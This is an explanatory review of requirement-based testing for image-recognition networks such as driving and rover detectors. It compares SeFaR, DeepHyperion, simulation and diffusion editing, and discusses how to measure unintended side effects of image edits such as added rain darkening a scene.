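*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts with images on which the network already behaves correctly and changes features that are not part of the requirement. For example, a network that must not accelerate towards the car ahead should meet that requirement whatever the car's colour.

The tester arranges the features in trees. For example, "vehicle in front" divides into type (truck, bus or sedan) and colour (black, green or blue). Most branches also have an open slot for unlisted features.

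An image editor then changes one feature according to a written instruction, and a program records which edited images make the network fail. A vision-language model compares each of these images with its original and describes the differences. The program groups similar descriptions, and the most common ones guide the next round of edits.

The researchers applied SeFaR to the driving network from the earlier study, a NASA rover's detector for cones and pedestrians, and a model that finds large rocks in photographs of Mars. For each requirement, they took 100 images and edited each one ten times per feature. On average, 93.4% of the edited images still met the precondition and 16.3% of the tests revealed a failure. The 16.3% figure excludes features whose first round of edits caused no failures, such as the background for four of the seven driving requirements, so it overstates how often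 edits cause failures.

The driving network wrongly accelerated in 39.7% of tests when the edit turned the vehicle ahead green, compared with 11.3% when it turned the vehicle blue and 10.5% when it changed the vehicle to a truck. The network may have associated green with a green traffic light, though the study didn't test this. The analysis also identified teal, which was not in the tree.

The researchers conclude that combined changes amplify the network's weaknesses, but the evidence is mixed. For the rule against steering left from the leftmost lane, the failure rate was 29.1% with new lighting, 26.7% with a new traffic-light pole, and 51.3% with both. If the two changes caused failures independently, the combined rate would be 48% (1 − 0.709 × 0.733). Green trucks caused failures less often (25.5%) than the colour green alone.

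Changing the whole background made the network break the same rule in 90.3% of tests, compared with at most 0.3% when the RBT4DNN study tested this network and rule. Much of this gap is probably because RBT4DNN's generator learned from images of a single simulated town, much like the network's training images, whereas the editor could add scenery from anywhere. Neither figure estimates the failure rate on real roads.

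### Features that a program can measure or set

DeepHyperion (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier test generator, uses features that experts choose and a program can measure. Three assessors examined handwritten digits, agreed on four features and rated 630 images. The researchers then looked for measurements that matched the ratings.

| Feature | Measurement | Correlation with ratings |
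|---|---|---|
| Boldness | number of light pixels | 0.67 |
| Smoothness | average angle of the curves | 0.05 |
| Discontinuity | distances between parts of the digit | 0.90 |
| Rotation | slope of a line fitted to the pixels | 0.43 |

The researchers dropped smoothness, a feature on which the assessors had also often disagreed. DeepHyperion stores each digit as a set of curves, alters the curves slightly, and measures two features of the resulting image to place it in a cell on a grid. For each cell, it keeps the image that is closest to being misclassified or, if any are misclassified, the one that is most clearly so. In one hour, the tool found misclassified digits in more than 100 cells for every pair of features.

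An image's cell depends on how the finished image looks rather than what the generator was supposed to draw, so an unintended change in boldness moves the image to another cell. But a cell is only as meaningful as the measurements that define it. Counting light pixels is an imperfect measure of boldness, because a thin 8 can have as many as a bold 1. No measurement this simple exists for rain in a photograph.

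In a simulator such as CARLA, the tester sets the factors before the program draws the image. The tester can add rain without moving the sun or any car, so simulation comes closer than other kinds of testing to varying each factor separately. Simulated tests are limited by their realism and by the choice of conditions. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, note that rendering gives precise control of several variables but that weather such as snow is very hard to model.

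Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to overcome these limits in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* by changing the simulator's camera images with diffusion models while the simulator still computed the car's movement. In 108 simulated drives under new conditions, four lane-keeping systems failed 600 times, 20 times as often as under the simulator's own conditions. Depending on the editing method, 52% to 99% of the edited images were valid.

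The best method keeps the road's pixels and repaints everything else. This preserves the lanes, but it leaves a bare road in a snowy landscape and doesn't change the car's grip, so passing such tests shows little about driving on snow.

### When adding rain also darkens the scene

Starting from a stated condition, such as rain, solves the naming problem because a person can check whether an image shows it. But an edit that adds rain may not be restrictive in Shu and colleagues' sense, because it may also darken the scene.

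SeFaR assumes that an edit changes only the target feature, but its evaluation measures only whether the precondition still holds. Edits to the background also changed the lighting, which is how lighting emerged as a cause of failure. Adding a traffic-light pole may also make the scene look like an intersection, which the rule about steering left excludes.

Generators learn from images in which some attributes usually occur together. *Beyond Target Scores* (2026), a paper on medical images, explains that a common editing method relies on the assumption that one finding can be strengthened without altering others, and that correlated clinical data violate this assumption. Generators also fill in details that a prompt leaves out. According to *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025), a prompt for a doctor may consistently produce a man in a white coat. A prompt for rain might likewise keep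 producing dark city streets.

Some studies have measured side effects. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) edited generated aerial images to make the values of each attribute about equally common. This worked for scene type, season and the presence of vehicles, but the distribution of weather became almost twice as uneven. They suspect that the generator couldn't produce certain combinations of attribute values, so side effects may explain only part of the increase. In one example, an edit from cloudy to sunny also changed the positions and colours of the cars.

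Training image editing models to avoid side effects has helped only a little so far. In *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for carrying out the instruction and leaving everything else unchanged. Over 600 examples, pixel changes outside the target area fell by 8.4%.

None of these studies measured how much added rain darkens a street scene, so testers have to measure it for the editor they use.

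The darkening can be correct, since rain clouds block sunlight. If the class should represent rain as cars encounter it in service, the images should be darker by a realistic amount. Dünkel and colleagues deliberately let their generated weather include the other changes that usually come with it. To locate a fault, however, the tester needs to change only the rain. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) describes an editor for driving videos that first adds snow, rain streaks or standing water and then computes the lighting separately, so it could produce both kinds of image.

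### Checking for side effects

A tester can run a set of attribute classifiers on each image before and after the edit. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, summarise the results as a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{average change in the target attribute's score}}{\text{average change in the other attributes' scores}}$$

Neither average depends on the direction of the change. On portraits, six methods for adding a smile had ratios between 0.95 and 4.5. For enlarging the nose, the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.1, so the other attributes changed about as much as the nose did.

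The ratio can hide an important side effect. Suppose an edit changes the rain score by 4 points and the darkness score by 4 points, and leaves nine other attributes alone. The average change in the ten non-target attributes is 0.4, so the ratio is an excellent 10. Reporting each attribute's change separately, with its sign, is safer because an editor that darkens every scene is a bigger problem than one that darkens half of them and brightens the rest.

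The tester also needs a control in which the editor redraws the image without being asked to change anything. He et al. include one, and the scores shift even in that control.

Classifiers can also confuse factors. For example, a classifier may mistake darkness for rain if most rainy images in its training data were dark. Human raters can check a sample of image pairs, preferably in random order and without knowing which image is the original. A suitable question from *GEditBench v2* (2026), an image-editing benchmark, is whether colour or lighting shifted in regions that the edit should not have affected.

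Automatic filters also need to be checked. Dünkel and colleagues labelled generated images by hand to test filters that remove images no longer showing the intended object. A filter based on CLIP, a model that compares images with text, removed 90% of the bad images but also 36% of the good ones. Their own filter removed 88% of the bad images and 12% of the good ones. The good images that the CLIP filter removed were often difficult, so the classifier under test looked more robust than it was.

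If the check shows that the rain edit also darkens the images, the tester can measure how much the darkening matters. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in the original images and 12% after the rain edit. The tester then darkens copies of the originals by the same amount, without adding rain, and the detector misses 10%. Most of the increase therefore comes from the darkening.

### Unlisted conditions, traceability and cost

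A latent partition needs no list of conditions, so it can separate images by a property that nobody thought of, if the latent code encodes it. Lists written by people leave gaps. DeepHyperion's assessors noticed rotation only when they met to discuss their first ratings. Panev and colleagues started with nine types of scene, but 44.5% of a sample from DOTAv2, a collection of real aerial images, matched none of them.

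Vision-language models can extend a list of features, as SeFaR did with teal. But SeFaR looks for new features only among edits that have already caused a failure, and the edits start from features on the list. The model therefore cannot add a feature such as dirt on the lens unless one of those edits happens to produce it.

Stated features make it easier to trace tests back to requirements. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues point out that developers of critical systems such as aircraft have to do this. With RBT4DNN, the requirement supplies both the prompt and the rule for judging the output, so a failure can be traced to a sentence that an engineer can read and correct, whereas a failure in a latent interval has no such link to a requirement.

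The methods differ in the labels and computation they need. RBT4DNN needs labels for the whole training set, while a hundred labelled images were enough to improve latent axes in the few-label study by Locatello and colleagues. RBT4DNN also needs a new fine-tuning run for each requirement. For the driving data, each run took 82.5 minutes on average on one high-end graphics processor, or under ten hours for seven requirements. Covering all 190 pairs of 20 conditions would take about 11 days, and some pairs might have too few images to learn from. SeFaR needs no training for its edits but makes 1,000 of them for each feature and requirement.

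A latent partition needs only one autoencoder for all the requirements, and counting combinations afterwards is easy. Finding out what the intervals mean takes the most work, but a tester can skip this step if the only aim is to spread tests widely.

### Using both

A tester can use latent axes to divide labelled night images into intervals, and also to check how varied a set of generated images is. RBT4DNN found almost no failures for four of the driving requirements, but a thousand passed tests are weak evidence if the images are nearly identical. Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues suggest adding latent coverage for this situation.

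To do this, a tester could encode the real images that meet the precondition and divide each axis into intervals that each hold an equal share of them. Intervals based on the whole data set would not work well, because a class such as "night" may occupy only one end of an axis. The tester could then look for intervals without any generated images to find which kinds of night scene the generator has left out. A measure such as Input Distribution Coverage could be used in the same way to count missing combinations of intervals.

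The tester can look at real images from an empty interval and try to describe what they share. If they all show light reflected from a wet road, the tester adds "reflections" to the list. A classifier or human raters can then check for reflections in new images, so the class no longer depends on the axis that led to it.

Both methods could miss distant pedestrians, because a vision-language model may also fail to mention a figure a few pixels tall. For these pedestrians, the tester needs images in which someone has marked the pedestrian's position, or images from a simulator that placed the pedestrian there.
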